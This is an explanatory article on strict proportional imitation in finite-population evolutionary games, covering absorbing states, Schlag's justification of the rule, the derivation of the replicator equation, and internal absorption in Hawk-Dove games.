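# Proportional imitation and absorbing states in finite-population evolutionary games

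## What is proportional imitation, and what is an absorbing state?

Evolutionary game theory studies how strategies spread through a population whose members repeatedly play the same game with one another. In the 1970s, John Maynard Smith and George Price dropped classical game theory's assumption that players reason about each other's reasoning. They treated a strategy's payoff as reproductive success, so strategies with high payoffs leave more copies. Traulsen and Hauert (2008), in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, describe how the same mathematics can also represent cultural evolution, in which successful behaviour spreads because people copy it. Proportional imitation is a copying rule in which a player compares payoffs with one other player and, if the other player's is higher, switches to that player's strategy with a probability proportional to the difference.

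In a finite population, the long-run outcome depends partly on chance, because chance affects who observes whom. Under pure imitation, nothing changes once everyone plays the same strategy. However, the population is certain to reach such a state only under a condition that many authors leave out. The literature usually says simply that everyone eventually plays the same strategy. Whether the condition holds depends on details of the imitation rule that look harmless.

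### Games with two strategies

Four payoffs describe a two-player game with two strategies, A and B. Each is what a player using the strategy on the left earns against an opponent using the strategy at the top.

| | against A | against B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | a | b |
| **B** | c | d |

When A is rare in a large population, nearly every opponent plays B, so an A player earns about b and a B player about d. A therefore does better when rare if b > d, and by the same reasoning B does better when rare if c > a. Ignoring ties, these two comparisons sort the games into classes.

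| Class | Payoffs | Who does better when rare | Usual example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance (here of A) | a > c and b > d | A only | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| Coordination | a > c and d > b | neither | Stag Hunt |
| Anti-coordination | c > a and b > d | both | Hawk-Dove, also called Snowdrift |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player cooperates or defects. *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation* (Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco, 2006) uses payoffs of 3 each for mutual cooperation and 2 each for mutual defection. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 1. Whatever the opponent does, a player gets one more by defecting, so defection dominates, even though two defectors earn less than two cooperators. In the Stag Hunt, hunters must work together to catch a stag, but anyone can catch a hare alone, so hunting stag is a good idea only if enough others do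 it too.

In the Hawk-Dove game, a player does better by choosing the opposite strategy to its opponent's. Two doves share a prize, a hawk takes all of it from a dove, and two hawks fight over it and risk injury. Galla (2010), in *Imitation, internal absorption and the reversal of local drift*, sets the prize at 1 and the loss from injury at 2. A hawk then earns 1 against a dove but loses 1/2 on average against another hawk, while a dove earns 1/2 against a dove and nothing against a hawk. A lone hawk among doves therefore does better than the doves, and a lone dove among hawks also does better than its neighbors, because it earns nothing while they lose 1/2 on average when they fight each other.

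The names of the classes vary. Traulsen and Hauert use "bistability" for coordination and "coexistence" for anti-coordination. *Large Fluctuations and Fixation in Evolutionary Games* (2010) uses "anti-coordination", and *Dynamical compatibility for finite and infinite population models used in genetics* (2025) uses "coexistence".

### The rule

Strict proportional imitation is an update rule, a procedure that determines who may change strategy at each step and with what probability. Each step works as follows.

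1. Draw a focal player at random, and then a different player as the model.
2. Compare the focal player's payoff, $\pi_f$, with the model's, $\pi_m$.
3. If the model earned more, the focal player adopts the model's strategy with probability $(\pi_m - \pi_f)/\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the largest payoff difference that can arise.
4. Otherwise, do nothing.

Dividing by $\Delta$ keeps the probability from exceeding 1. Fontanari (2024), in *Imitation dynamics and the replicator equation*, gives the rule in this form and counts each step as 1/N of a unit of time in a population of N players. One unit therefore contains N draws, in which some players may be drawn twice and others not at all. Szabó and Fáth, in *Evolutionary games on graphs*, trace proportional imitation to work by Karl Schlag and Dirk Helbing in the late 1990s. Galla's more general rule has a parameter that lets players with exactly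 equal payoffs switch at a constant rate, and Galla calls imitation "strict" when that rate is zero.

Proportionality links the rule to the replicator equation, the standard differential equation for infinite populations. Under a cruder rule, "imitate if better", players are equally likely to copy anyone with a higher payoff, however small the difference. Under strict imitation, players never copy someone with a lower payoff, whereas they occasionally do under the local update rule and the Fermi rule.

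The four steps do not define the payoff. In Galla's model, it is a player's average result against everyone else in the population. In Fontanari's model, and in the model of crime and policing in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025), each player meets one random opponent, and the payoff is the result of that encounter. Two players with the same strategy always earn the same average payoff, but their payoffs from single encounters can differ, and a player with the generally worse strategy can earn more than one with the better strategy through a lucky meeting.

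In the steps above, one player updates at a time. *On the Imitation Strategy for Games on Graphs* (2011) instead analyses a version in which all players update together. It also gives "replicator rule" as another name for proportional imitation.

### Ten players in a Stag Hunt

For example, suppose ten players each choose to hunt stag or hare. Hunting stag gives a payoff of 4 against another stag hunter and 0 otherwise, while hunting hare always gives 3. This is a coordination game because stag is the better choice against a stag hunter (4 > 3) and hare is the better choice against a hare hunter (3 > 0).

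Let n be the number of stag hunters. Each of them faces nine other players, of whom n − 1 hunt stag, because nobody plays against themselves. The average payoffs are therefore

$$\pi_{\text{stag}}(n) = \frac{4(n-1)}{9}, \qquad \pi_{\text{hare}}(n) = 3.$$

| Stag hunters, n | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average payoff, stag | 0 | 0.44 | 0.89 | 1.33 | 1.78 | 2.22 | 2.67 | 3.11 | 3.56 |
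| Average payoff, hare | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The two payoffs are equal at n = 7.75, but n must be a whole number. Hare has the higher payoff with seven stag hunters, and stag does with eight. In an infinite population, the payoffs would be equal when exactly 3/4 of players hunt stag, or 7.5 players in ten. The threshold is a quarter of a player higher here because players don't play against themselves. Traulsen and colleagues write out this correction for any two-strategy game, and it matters less as N grows.

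When n = 5 and players compare average payoffs, the population loses a stag hunter in one step if the focal player hunts stag (probability 5/10), the model hunts hare (5/9) and the copying succeeds. The payoff gap is 3 − 16/9 = 11/9. The largest gap at any n is 3, when a lone stag hunter earns nothing, so copying succeeds with probability (11/9)/3 = 11/27, or about 0.41. Multiplying the three probabilities gives about 0.11. The population cannot gain a stag hunter in this step, because a hare hunter who draws a stag hunter as model sees a lower payoff and keeps hunting hare.

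### The population as a Markov chain

That calculation used only n. It did not matter which five players hunted stag, or how the population had arrived at five, because the population is well-mixed, meaning that any player can meet and copy any other with equal chance. A process whose next step depends only on its current state is a Markov chain. The textbook chapter *Markov Chains* reproduces R. A. Howard's picture of one as a frog that jumps between lily pads, with chances that depend only on its current pad.

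For two strategies the pads form a row, n = 0, 1, …, N, where n now counts the players of strategy A. If one player updates at a time, n can rise by one, fall by one or stay put. Write $T^+(n)$ for the probability of a rise and $T^-(n)$ for that of a fall. Under strict proportional imitation with average payoffs,

$$T^+(n) = \frac{N-n}{N}\cdot\frac{n}{N-1}\cdot\frac{\max(\pi_A-\pi_B,\,0)}{\Delta},$$

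and $T^-(n)$ is the same expression with $\pi_A$ and $\pi_B$ exchanged. Ten players and two strategies make eleven states; a third strategy would make sixty-six.

*Analysis of these models*, a chapter of an online textbook on simulated evolutionary games, works out all the transition probabilities for ten players in a coordination game. Two players of strategy 0 get 1 each, two players of strategy 1 get 2 each, and players of different strategies get nothing. The players follow "imitate if better" and compare payoffs from single encounters. From an even split, the number playing strategy 1 rises to six with probability 0.123, falls to four with probability 0.069, and otherwise stays at five. Once all ten play the same strategy, the probability of staying there is exactly 1.

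States of that kind are absorbing, which means that the process never leaves once it reaches one. A closed class is a set of states that the process can move among but never leave, so an absorbing state is a closed class with one member. *Symbiosis emergence and abandonment in nature* (2025) uses the term "absorbing set" for a closed class. A larger closed class appears in *Deterministic evolutionary game dynamics in finite populations* (2009), where very strong selection removes the randomness from the direction of change. In a coexistence game whose balance point falls between two whole numbers, the population then flips forever between the two neighbouring states, which form a closed class together although neither is absorbing.

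Fixation is absorption in a state where everyone plays one particular strategy, and the fixation probability is the chance of that outcome from a given start. *Nonequilibrium Statistical Mechanics* (2026) defines it, for the spread of a gene, as the probability of reaching N copies before reaching 0. Traulsen and Hauert compute it by looking one step ahead. If $\phi_n$ is the probability that A takes over from n players, then

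$$\phi_n = T^-(n)\,\phi_{n-1} + \left[1 - T^-(n) - T^+(n)\right]\phi_n + T^+(n)\,\phi_{n+1},$$

with $\phi_0 = 0$ and $\phi_N = 1$. When rises and falls are equally likely in every mixed state, the solution is simply $\phi_n = n/N$. Their general solution involves the ratios $T^-(n)/T^+(n)$, so it presupposes that $T^+(n)$ is never zero in a mixed state. The ten stag and hare hunters already break that assumption at n = 5. Traulsen and Hauert also take the probability that B wins to be one minus the probability that A wins, which is correct only if the population cannot stop anywhere in between.

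### Why uniform states are absorbing

In a uniform state everyone plays the same strategy, so the focal player already has the strategy of any model they draw, and copying it changes nothing. This argument does not depend on payoffs, so it applies to every rule in which players change strategy only by copying someone in the population, even a rule of always copying whichever of two players has the lower payoff.

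Szabó and Fáth call such rules non-innovative because a strategy that has died out cannot come back. Mutation, in which a player switches to a random strategy whether or not anyone plays it, can bring a lost strategy back, so *Evolution of Coordination Through Institutional Incentives* (2025) calls uniform states absorbing only in the absence of mutation. An absorbing state need not be good, and a player in it might still do better by switching strategies. Ten cooperators in a Prisoner's Dilemma would each gain by defecting, but they keep cooperating because there is no defector to copy.

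"Pairwise comparison" has two meanings. Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco used the term for imitation under the Fermi rule, and Traulsen and Hauert apply it to a wider class of rules in which a focal player compares payoffs with a model and may copy that model. In economics it usually refers to a family of dynamics that Sandholm (2015), in *Population Games and Deterministic Evolutionary Dynamics*, lists separately from imitative dynamics. In that family, a player picks a candidate strategy directly from the list of possible ones, whether or not anyone is playing it, and may switch if it has a higher payoff than the current one. The ten cooperators would then not be stuck, because one of them would eventually consider defecting, find that it has a higher payoff and switch. A theorem about pairwise comparison in Sandholm's sense can therefore be false for imitation.

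### The condition usually left out

The uniform states are absorbing, but this does not guarantee that the population will reach one. Ishikawa and Fontanari write that their finite, purely imitative process "must eventually converge to an absorbing state", by which they mean fixation. Traulsen and colleagues likewise say that a finite Snowdrift population ends up all cooperators or all defectors. This is correct for the Fermi rule, because the population can move in either direction from every mixed state, but it does not follow just from the process being finite and imitative.

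A finite population is certain to be absorbed eventually if and only if an absorbing state can be reached from every state, perhaps in many steps. LibreTexts' *Absorbing Markov Chains* includes this condition in its definition of an absorbing chain, and Brilliant's *An absorbing Markov chain* notes that a chain can have several absorbing states and still not be an absorbing chain. To prove that the condition is sufficient, we can pick a route from each state to an absorbing state. Let L be the number of steps in the longest of these routes and q the probability of the least likely one. From any state, the process is absorbed within the next L steps with probability at least q. The probability that it has not been absorbed after k stretches of L steps is therefore at most $(1-q)^k$, which shrinks to zero as k grows. The condition is also necessary, because a population that starts in a state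 with no route to an absorbing state will never be absorbed.

The textbook's ten-player population passes the test because every mixed state has a route to a uniform one. When between two and eight players use strategy 1, that number can rise or fall. When only one player uses either strategy, that player has nobody of the same kind to meet, so they earn nothing and nobody copies them. The only possible change is for the lone player to switch, which makes the population uniform.

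Even where the condition holds, it guarantees only that the population eventually reaches some absorbing state. The usual conclusion, that everyone ends up playing one strategy, requires that a uniform state be reachable from every state. Strict proportional imitation can fail this requirement because a player cannot copy another who has the same payoff. Galla showed that a Hawk-Dove population whose members compare average payoffs can stop changing permanently with both strategies still in play.

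## Why make the chance of copying proportional to the payoff difference?

In *Why Imitate, and if so, How?*, Schlag (1996) looked for the best way to choose an action when payoffs are uncertain, memory is short and each player sees the result of only one other player's choice. The best rule was strict proportional imitation. Schlag published the work as a journal article in 1998.

The argument strongly supports proportionality. It supports never copying a player with a lower payoff much less strongly, even though that part of the rule is what can leave a population stuck with two strategies.

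### What a good rule has to do

In Schlag's model, N players repeatedly choose from the same short list of actions. Each action gives a random payoff from its own fixed distribution, a setup called a multi-armed bandit. The players know only the lowest and highest possible payoffs. After each round, every player sees the action and payoff of one other player, then chooses an action for the next round and forgets everything else. Players have to use the same rule in every bandit with those actions and payoff bounds. Schlag also assumes that any player c is as likely to observe d as d is to observe c.

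Schlag calls a rule "improving" if the expected payoff never falls from one round to the next, whatever the payoff distributions are and however many players use each action. This can mean the expected payoff of a newcomer who replaces a random member of the population and starts with that member's last action, or the average expected payoff of a population in which everyone uses the rule. Schlag shows that the same rules are improving in both senses.

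The rule "never switch" passes trivially. So does "always switch to what you saw", because observation is symmetric, which means that on average as many individuals move from A to B as from B to A.

Schlag doesn't need to assume that players only imitate, because improving rules never lead a player to try an action that neither player used. If someone who used A and saw B sometimes switched to C, this would lower their expected payoff in a bandit where A and B are equally good but C always pays the minimum. This is true even for a player who has just received the lowest possible payoff from A, since that might have been bad luck, whereas C might pay it every time.

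### Why the net flow must be linear

Players would like to move towards the action with the higher mean payoff, but they see only individual results. Suppose that an A player earned x and observes a B player who earned y. Write $[z]_+$ for z when z is positive and for zero otherwise, and let $\Delta$ be the highest possible payoff minus the lowest. Under strict proportional imitation, the A player switches with probability $[y-x]_+/\Delta$. If the B player observes the A player instead, the B player switches with probability $[x-y]_+/\Delta$. At least one of these is always zero, and their difference is

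$$\frac{[y-x]_+}{\Delta}-\frac{[x-y]_+}{\Delta}=\frac{y-x}{\Delta}.$$

The mean of a difference is the difference of the means, so averaging over the random payoffs gives a net flow from A to B of $(\pi_B-\pi_A)/\Delta$ per pair of players, where $\pi_A$ and $\pi_B$ are the mean payoffs. On balance, players move towards the better action, although none of them knows which one it is. This net flow depends only on the means of the two payoff distributions.

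Schlag's main theorem is that every improving rule has this form. A rule is improving if and only if players switch only to actions they observe and, for every pair of actions,

$$P(A\to B\mid x,y)-P(B\to A\mid y,x)=\sigma\,(y-x),\qquad 0\le\sigma\le\frac1\Delta.$$

The constant $\sigma$ can differ between pairs of actions, but it can't depend on x or y.

To see why no other form works, write $g(x,y)$ for the left-hand side. Let A always pay x, and let B pay either a smaller amount y or a larger amount z. If the odds make B's mean slightly higher than x, the net flow must not favour A. If they make it slightly lower, the net flow must not favour B. The net flow is therefore zero when the means are equal, which happens when B pays y with probability $(z-x)/(z-y)$ and z otherwise. This gives

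$$(z-x)\,g(x,y)+(x-y)\,g(x,z)=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{g(x,y)}{y-x}=\frac{g(x,z)}{z-x}.$$

The net flow per unit of payoff difference is therefore the same for every loss and gain. If g curved anywhere, the worse action would spread in some bandit.

### A steady 1 against an occasional 1.1

Always copying whoever did better can favor an action with a lower mean payoff. Suppose A always yields 1, while B yields 1.1 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise. B's mean payoff is only 0.66, but B does better than A in 60% of comparisons.

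| Rule | Flow from A to B | Flow from B to A | Net flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always copy the better result | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 towards B |
| Copy in proportion to the gap | 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 | 0.4 × 1 = 0.40 | 0.34 towards A |

The net flow of 0.34 in the second row equals the difference between the means, 1 − 0.66. Dividing that row by $\Delta = 1.1$ gives the probabilities 0.055, 0.364 and 0.309.

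In a large population where each player has on average one chance to update per unit of time, always copying the better result reduces A's share of players from 90% to 10% in about 22 units of time, while proportional copying raises it from 10% to 90% in about 14.

In Schlag's own counterexample, the roles are reversed and the steady action is the worse one. For instance, in most comparisons a certain payoff of 0.3 beats a gamble that pays 1 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise, although the gamble pays 0.4 on average. Schlag argues that "imitate if better" fails because it cannot distinguish lucky payoffs from certain ones.

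The cruder rule, "imitate if better", does work in some conditions. Its expected improvement is never negative if each payoff is the action's mean plus noise from a distribution common to all actions. If players can see the mean payoffs of their own action and the one they observe, Schlag finds that "imitate if better" is the unique best rule. Models in which players compare average payoffs from playing against the whole population therefore need some other reason for proportionality, because averaging has already removed the noise that made it useful.

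One possible reason is that switching has a random cost. If the cost is equally likely to take any value from 0 to $\Delta$, a player who switches whenever the gain exceeds the cost will copy with a probability proportional to the gain. Schlag attributes this justification to Antonio Cabrales.

### Choosing among the linear rules

The expected improvement from a pair of actions is proportional to $\sigma(\pi_B-\pi_A)^2$, so a larger $\sigma$ is always better. But if $\sigma$ exceeded $1/\Delta$, a player with the lowest possible payoff who saw the highest possible payoff would have to switch with a probability above 1. The best rate is therefore $1/\Delta$ for every N, and strict proportional imitation at this rate does at least as well as any other improving rule in every bandit and population state.

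However, other rules reach the same rate. Take payoffs between 0 and 1, so that $\Delta=1$, and two players who earned 0.5 and 0.7.

| Rule | Chance of copying after earning x and seeing y | Player with 0.5 copies | Player with 0.7 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict proportional imitation | $[y-x]_+$ | 0.2 | 0 |
| Switch according to dissatisfaction | $1-x$ | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Local update rule at full strength | $\tfrac12+\tfrac12(y-x)$ | 0.6 | 0.4 |

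The difference is 0.2 in every row, so the expected improvement is the same. Players following the dissatisfaction rule don't need to know what the other player earned.

Of the rules tied for the top rate, Schlag prefers strict proportional imitation because it is the only one under which nobody ever copies a lower payoff. It also involves the fewest switches, because when the difference between two probabilities is fixed, both are smallest if the lower one is zero. Fewer switches mean less random variation in the population's average payoff in the next round. These reasons are reasonable but secondary, since the local update rule is just as good on the main criterion even though its players sometimes copy someone who did worse.

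The tie-break can even favor a rule that switches more often. *Social Learning between Groups* (2022) considers novices who observe a more experienced group, in which a larger share already uses the better action. Novices still improve under proportional imitation, but they switch too rarely, because being in the experienced group is itself a sign of a good choice. They do better if they always copy an experienced player who earned more. When the experienced player earned less, they should keep their own action with a probability proportional to the payoff difference and otherwise copy. In the example above, the player with 0.5 would copy with certainty and the player with 0.7 would copy with probability 0.8. These probabilities again differ by 0.2, so the two rules perform equally well when the groups are equally experienced. Experienced players who observe novices should never switch.

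### Seeing two players, and absolute expediency

With two observations, no rule is best in every bandit. Schlag (1996), in *Which one should I imitate?*, instead identifies the best of the rules that never do worse than proportional imitation with one observation. For payoffs between 0 and 1, a player who earned x and sees two players with different actions and payoffs y and z copies the one who earned y with probability

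$$\tfrac12\,(2-z)\,[y-x]_+.$$

Players still never copy a lower payoff, but they take it into account. If z is 0, the chance of copying y is the same as if the player had seen y alone, and if z is 1, the chance is half as large.

Copying the best of the three results fails for the same reason as "imitate if better". Suppose one action always yields 0.2 and another yields 1 with probability 0.3. The second is better on average, but in a large population the first spreads whatever the current shares are. Under Schlag's adjusted rule, by contrast, a large population moves in the same direction as it does with one observation, but up to twice as fast. The increase in speed is largest when average payoffs are low.

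Related work starts from absolute expediency, the property that the expected payoff rises strictly unless there is nothing to gain. In Schlag's model with random observation, the rules with this property are the improving rules for which $\sigma$ is positive for every pair of actions. Morales (2003), in *Absolutely expedient imitative behavior*, studied a single decision maker who chooses each action with some probability and observes a population facing the same problem. The property again leads to proportional imitation, in which the probability of the action just played changes in proportion to the difference between the payoff received and the payoff observed. Börgers, Morales and Sarin (2004), in *Expedient and Monotone Learning Rules*, found a large variety of learning rules with this and similar properties, all related to the replicator equation.

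### Where the argument stops

The bounds on payoffs are essential. If payoffs could be arbitrarily large, the highest admissible rate would be zero, and no rule could both satisfy the requirement and ever raise the expected payoff. Loose bounds slow the spread of better actions. If the players choosing between 1 and an occasional 1.1 knew only that payoffs lay between 0 and 110, they would have to copy one hundredth as often, and A would need about 1,400 units of time to spread instead of 14.

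The requirement is also very cautious, since it rules out any expected loss in any bandit. A player who knows more about the environment may do better with another rule. For example, if payoffs are not random, "imitate if better" leads players to the better action much faster. Schlag accepts this and describes the result as a benchmark for players with almost no information.

The theorem originally concerns decisions under uncertainty. The economist Ania describes this setting as a game against nature, in which the odds do not respond to what players do. Schlag extends the result to two populations whose members meet at random to play a game. Within one round, each player still faces a kind of bandit, with odds that depend on what the other population is doing. But the extended result only requires players to move towards better replies to their opponents' current actions, which doesn't guarantee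 that anyone's payoff rises over time. In the Prisoner's Dilemma described earlier, copying spreads defection, and the average payoff falls from 3 to 2.

### From copying to the replicator equation

The payoff difference that makes the rule improving also produces the replicator equation. Helbing, in *Microscopic Foundation of Stochastic Game Dynamical Equations*, dates the rule to 1992 and derives the equation for players who compare average payoffs. At any given time, these players switch only from the strategy with the lower average payoff to the one with the higher, at a rate proportional to the difference.

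Fontanari derives it for single-encounter payoffs, where copying runs in both directions at once. Let p be the share of A players in a large population. Some have just earned a and others b, depending on whom they met. Write $p_\alpha$ for the share of the whole population that plays A and has just earned $\alpha$, and $q_\beta$ for the share that plays B and has just earned $\beta$. In one step, a B player with payoff $\beta$ copies an A player with payoff $\alpha$ with probability $q_\beta\,p_\alpha[\alpha-\beta]_+/\Delta$, and the opposite change has probability $p_\alpha\,q_\beta[\beta-\alpha]_+/\Delta$. Subtracting and adding up over all the payoffs gives the net movement towards A,

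$$\frac1\Delta\sum_{\alpha,\beta}p_\alpha\,q_\beta\,(\alpha-\beta).$$

Because $\alpha-\beta$ is a simple difference, the sum splits into a part with only A's payoffs and a part with only B's. The A payoffs add up to $p\,\pi_A$ and the B payoffs to $(1-p)\,\pi_B$. One successful copy changes the share by 1/N and one step lasts 1/N of a unit of time, so the net movement is also the rate of change of p:

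$$\frac{dp}{dt}=\frac1\Delta\Big[(1-p)\,p\,\pi_A-p\,(1-p)\,\pi_B\Big]=\frac1\Delta\,p(1-p)(\pi_A-\pi_B).$$

The population's average payoff is $\bar\pi=p\,\pi_A+(1-p)\,\pi_B$, so $(1-p)(\pi_A-\pi_B)$ equals $\pi_A-\bar\pi$. The result is therefore the replicator equation, with time rescaled by $\Delta$.

Fontanari's own proof follows the probability that one particular player uses A, then uses the law of large numbers to replace probabilities with population shares. Fontanari calls the proof "admittedly non-rigorous", but it shows that two assumptions in a 2005 proof by Traulsen, Claussen and Hauert are unnecessary, namely that players compare average payoffs and that they sometimes copy someone who did worse.

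The replicator equation describes the net flow between strategies, but not how often players switch. Suppose that in a Stag Hunt, 80% of a large population hunts stag, which pays 4 if the other player also hunts stag and 0 otherwise, while the rest hunt hare, which always pays 3. If players compare payoffs from single encounters, the flow towards stag is 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 and the flow towards hare is 0.2 × 3 = 0.6, leaving out factors common to both. If they compare average payoffs, which are 3.2 for stag and 3 for hare, the flow towards stag is 0.2 and nobody switches to hare. Both rules give a net flow of 0.2 and therefore the same replicator equation, but players switch seven times as often when they compare single encounters. In a finite population, the extra switching in both directions makes a large difference.

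### Where a nonlinear rule breaks the derivation

If the net chance of copying is a nonlinear function $g(\alpha-\beta)$, the double sum no longer splits, so the two mean payoffs no longer determine the direction of change. "Always copy the better result" is an extreme case, in which $g$ is 1 for any gain and −1 for any loss. When 60% of the population hunts stag, the average payoffs are 2.4 for stag and 3 for hare. Proportional copying gives a net flow of 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, towards hare. Always copying the better result gives 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, towards stag, because 60% of stag hunters earn 4, which is more than hare hunters earn, and the size of the other stag hunters' shortfall no longer matters.

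Loginov (2019), in *Ordinal Imitative Dynamics*, found the same reversal in a game where one strategy pays 10 against itself and 0 otherwise, while the other always pays 3. The first strategy has the higher average payoff when more than 30% of players use it, but its share shrinks whenever fewer than 50% do. In a game with only two distinct payoffs, though, always copying the better result does lead to the replicator equation, because every gap between unequal payoffs is the same size.

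Fontanari points out that the Fermi rule is also nonlinear and so does not lead to the replicator equation. How much this matters depends on what players compare. If they compare average payoffs, g is applied to a single gap, so in a game with two strategies the population still moves towards the one with the higher average payoff, but at a different speed. If they compare payoffs from single encounters, the population can move towards the strategy with the lower average payoff.

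### How long the equation remains a good guide

The derivation lets N grow without limit while time stays within a fixed span. Benaïm and Weibull (2003), in *Deterministic Approximation of Stochastic Evolution in Games*, make this precise for a broad class of update rules. For one population with two strategies, their bound on the chance that the share of A ever strays from the equation's solution by $\varepsilon$ or more before time T is

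$$2e^{-\varepsilon^2 cN}$$

for large enough N. With T fixed, the bound shrinks exponentially as the population grows. But c depends on T, and their proof gives it a value that itself shrinks exponentially as T increases. To get the same guarantee over a longer span, the population has to be far larger. *When Less is More* (2025), which applies one-way copying to a game between liars and the people they try to deceive, accordingly states the large-population limit "for fixed t".

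Helbing gives an example in which the replicator equation fails to describe a population. Players choose between two equally good conventions, such as VHS and Betamax video recorders, and gain by matching other people. They also occasionally switch at random. If random switching is rare enough, one convention wins in any given population, and chance can decide which. The average over many populations then describes none of them, and the equation does not predict even that average correctly. In Helbing's calculations, the equation starts to become inaccurate when the variance in the number of players using a convention exceeds about 4% of the squared mean. For a mean of 20 players, that is a standard deviation of 4.

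To find out where a population ends up, we have to take the limits in the opposite order, holding N fixed and letting time go to infinity, which can give a different answer. Suppose again that players choose between a steady 1 and an occasional 1.1, and that only one player has discovered the steady action, A. Under the replicator equation, A spreads from any positive share. In a finite population that updates one player at a time, A dies out with probability 0.15, the ratio of the two flows, 0.06 and 0.40. Everyone is then left with the worse action permanently, even though the expected payoff rose at every step. If ten players in a hundred start with A, the chance that it dies out is about six in a billion.

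Ishikawa and Fontanari write that the states where everyone plays one strategy "cease to be absorbing" in the infinite-population limit. More exactly, these states remain rest points of the equation, but a population that starts with both strategies can approach them but never reach them. Other features of finite populations also disappear in the limit. *From Discrete to Continuous Highest-earning Imitation Dynamics* (2026) studies players who copy the highest earner. Finite populations of these players can fluctuate forever, but with two strategies the fluctuations shrink to zero as the population grows.

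Benaïm and Weibull also examine the second order of limits. A population can stay near a stable rest point of the equation for a time that grows at least exponentially with N, then leave and never return. They prove that a population ends up uniform if two conditions hold: nobody adopts a strategy that has died out, and players of each surviving strategy always have some chance of abandoning it while other strategies are present. Strict proportional imitation with average payoffs violates the second condition, because players with the best-paid strategy never switch.

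One of Benaïm and Weibull's examples meets both. A player copies the model if the payoff gain exceeds a random threshold, which can be negative. If the threshold is equally likely to take any value from $-\Delta$ to $\Delta$, this is the local update rule at full strength. If it runs only from 0 to $\Delta$, it is strict proportional imitation. Both rules give the same replicator equation, at the same speed. In Galla's Hawk-Dove game, the population converges to half hawks and half doves under this equation and stays there. A finite population eventually becomes all hawks or all doves under the local update rule, but Galla showed that it can stop changing while both remain under strict proportional imitation with average payoffs.

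## Where does a population stop if players compare average payoffs?

When players compare average payoffs under strict proportional imitation, the number playing a strategy can move in only one direction from any point. In some games this leads to everyone playing the same strategy, and in others, such as Hawk-Dove, to a mixture of strategies that lasts forever.

### Why the population moves only one way

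Let n again be the number of A players in a well-mixed population of N, where one player updates at a time. Since all players of a strategy earn the same average payoff, the transition probabilities $T^+(n)$ and $T^-(n)$ depend on a single payoff gap, $D(n)=\pi_A(n)-\pi_B(n)$. If $D(n)$ is positive, $T^-(n)$ is zero, so n can rise but not fall. If $D(n)$ is negative, $T^+(n)$ is zero, so n can fall but not rise. If $D(n)$ is zero, n cannot change. Galla also observes that at most one of the two rates is positive.

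Two populations that start with the same n therefore pass through the same states in the same order. Chance determines only which individuals switch and how long the population stays in each state. The rest of the analysis requires only the sign of D(n) at each n.

To find that sign, compare one A player with one B player. They share N − 2 opponents, of whom n − 1 play A and N − n − 1 play B. Each also plays against the other, and in that game the A player earns b and the B player earns c. Adding up the differences gives

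$$(N-1)\,D(n)=(n-1)(a-c)+(N-n-1)(b-d)+(b-c).$$

The first two terms compare how well the strategies do against the same opponents. The last term compares what the two players earn from each other, and it matters less as the population grows. The whole expression is a straight line in n, so unless the gap is zero everywhere, it changes sign at most once. It is zero at

$$n^*=\frac{N(d-b)+a-d}{a-b-c+d},$$

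a formula that also appears in *Deterministic evolutionary game dynamics in finite populations*. What happens in the long run depends on whether the population moves towards n* or away from it, and on whether n* is a whole number.

### Dominance

In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1, where strategy A is defection, a defector earns one more than a cooperator against any shared opponent and three more when the two meet. With ten players, the gap in average payoff is therefore (8 × 1 + 3)/9 = 11/9 for any number of defectors n from 1 to 9. Under this rule a defector never copies a cooperator, so the number of defectors can rise but never fall, and a single defector is certain to take over.

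The same is true of any dominant strategy in a large enough population. This can fail in very small populations because of the last term. Suppose that a = 5, b = 2, c = 4 and d = 1. Strategy A is dominant, since it pays one more than B against either opponent. But when an A player meets a B player, the A player gets 2 and the B player gets 4. With five or more players, A takes over. With three, B takes over, although everyone would earn more by playing A. With four, the average payoffs are equal at every n, so the population never leaves its starting point.

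Fontanari mentions that this kind of freezing occurs at more than one population size in the N-player majority vote. Everyone in that game has the same mean payoff, although payoffs from individual games differ, so the population would stay wherever it started if players compared their means.

### Coordination

In a coordination game, D(n) is negative below n* and positive above it, so the population moves away from the balance point and the starting number determines the outcome. For the ten stag and hare hunters, the balance point is 7.75. If seven hunt stag, their number falls to six, which makes stag hunting even less rewarding, and the decline continues until none are left. If eight hunt stag, the other two eventually join them. The fixation probability of stag hunting is therefore 0 if seven or fewer hunt stag at the start and 1 if eight or more do.

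The threshold depends on group size as well as payoffs. In this Stag Hunt it is (3N + 1)/4, which is 3.25 for four players. Even three stag hunters therefore average less than a single hare hunter, because each earns 4 from two opponents and nothing from the third, an average of 2.67. In groups of four or fewer, hare hunting takes over from every mixed start.

When the threshold is a whole number, a population that starts exactly there does not move. With nine players, the threshold is 7. In a group of seven stag hunters and two hare hunters, each stag hunter earns 4 × 6/8 = 3, the same as a hare hunter, so the group stays as it is. No other state leads to this one, because the population moves away from it on both sides. If one player switched by accident, the group would end up hunting only stag or only hare. *Deterministic evolutionary game dynamics in finite populations* also finds fixation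 probabilities of 0 below the threshold and 1 above it, for a different process under very strong selection. But in that process, a population that starts at the threshold takes a step in a random direction, so each strategy wins half the time.

### Anti-coordination

In an anti-coordination game, D(n) is positive below n* and negative above it. The population then moves towards the balance point from both sides, except in very small groups where n* falls too close to the edge. Galla's analysis of strict proportional imitation starts from this case. If V is the prize in a Hawk-Dove game and C the loss from injury, the average payoffs of hawks and doves are equal when the number of hawks is

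$$n^*=\frac{V}{C}\,N+1.$$

For V = 1 and C = 2, this is N/2 + 1. Galla simulated a population of 100 from several mixed starts, and every run stopped at 51 hawks and 49 doves. Hawks earn more on average when there are fewer than 51 of them, so doves copy them, and the reverse happens when there are more than 51. At 51 both earn the same, so nobody switches. The state is absorbing although both strategies are still in use, which Galla calls "internal absorption".

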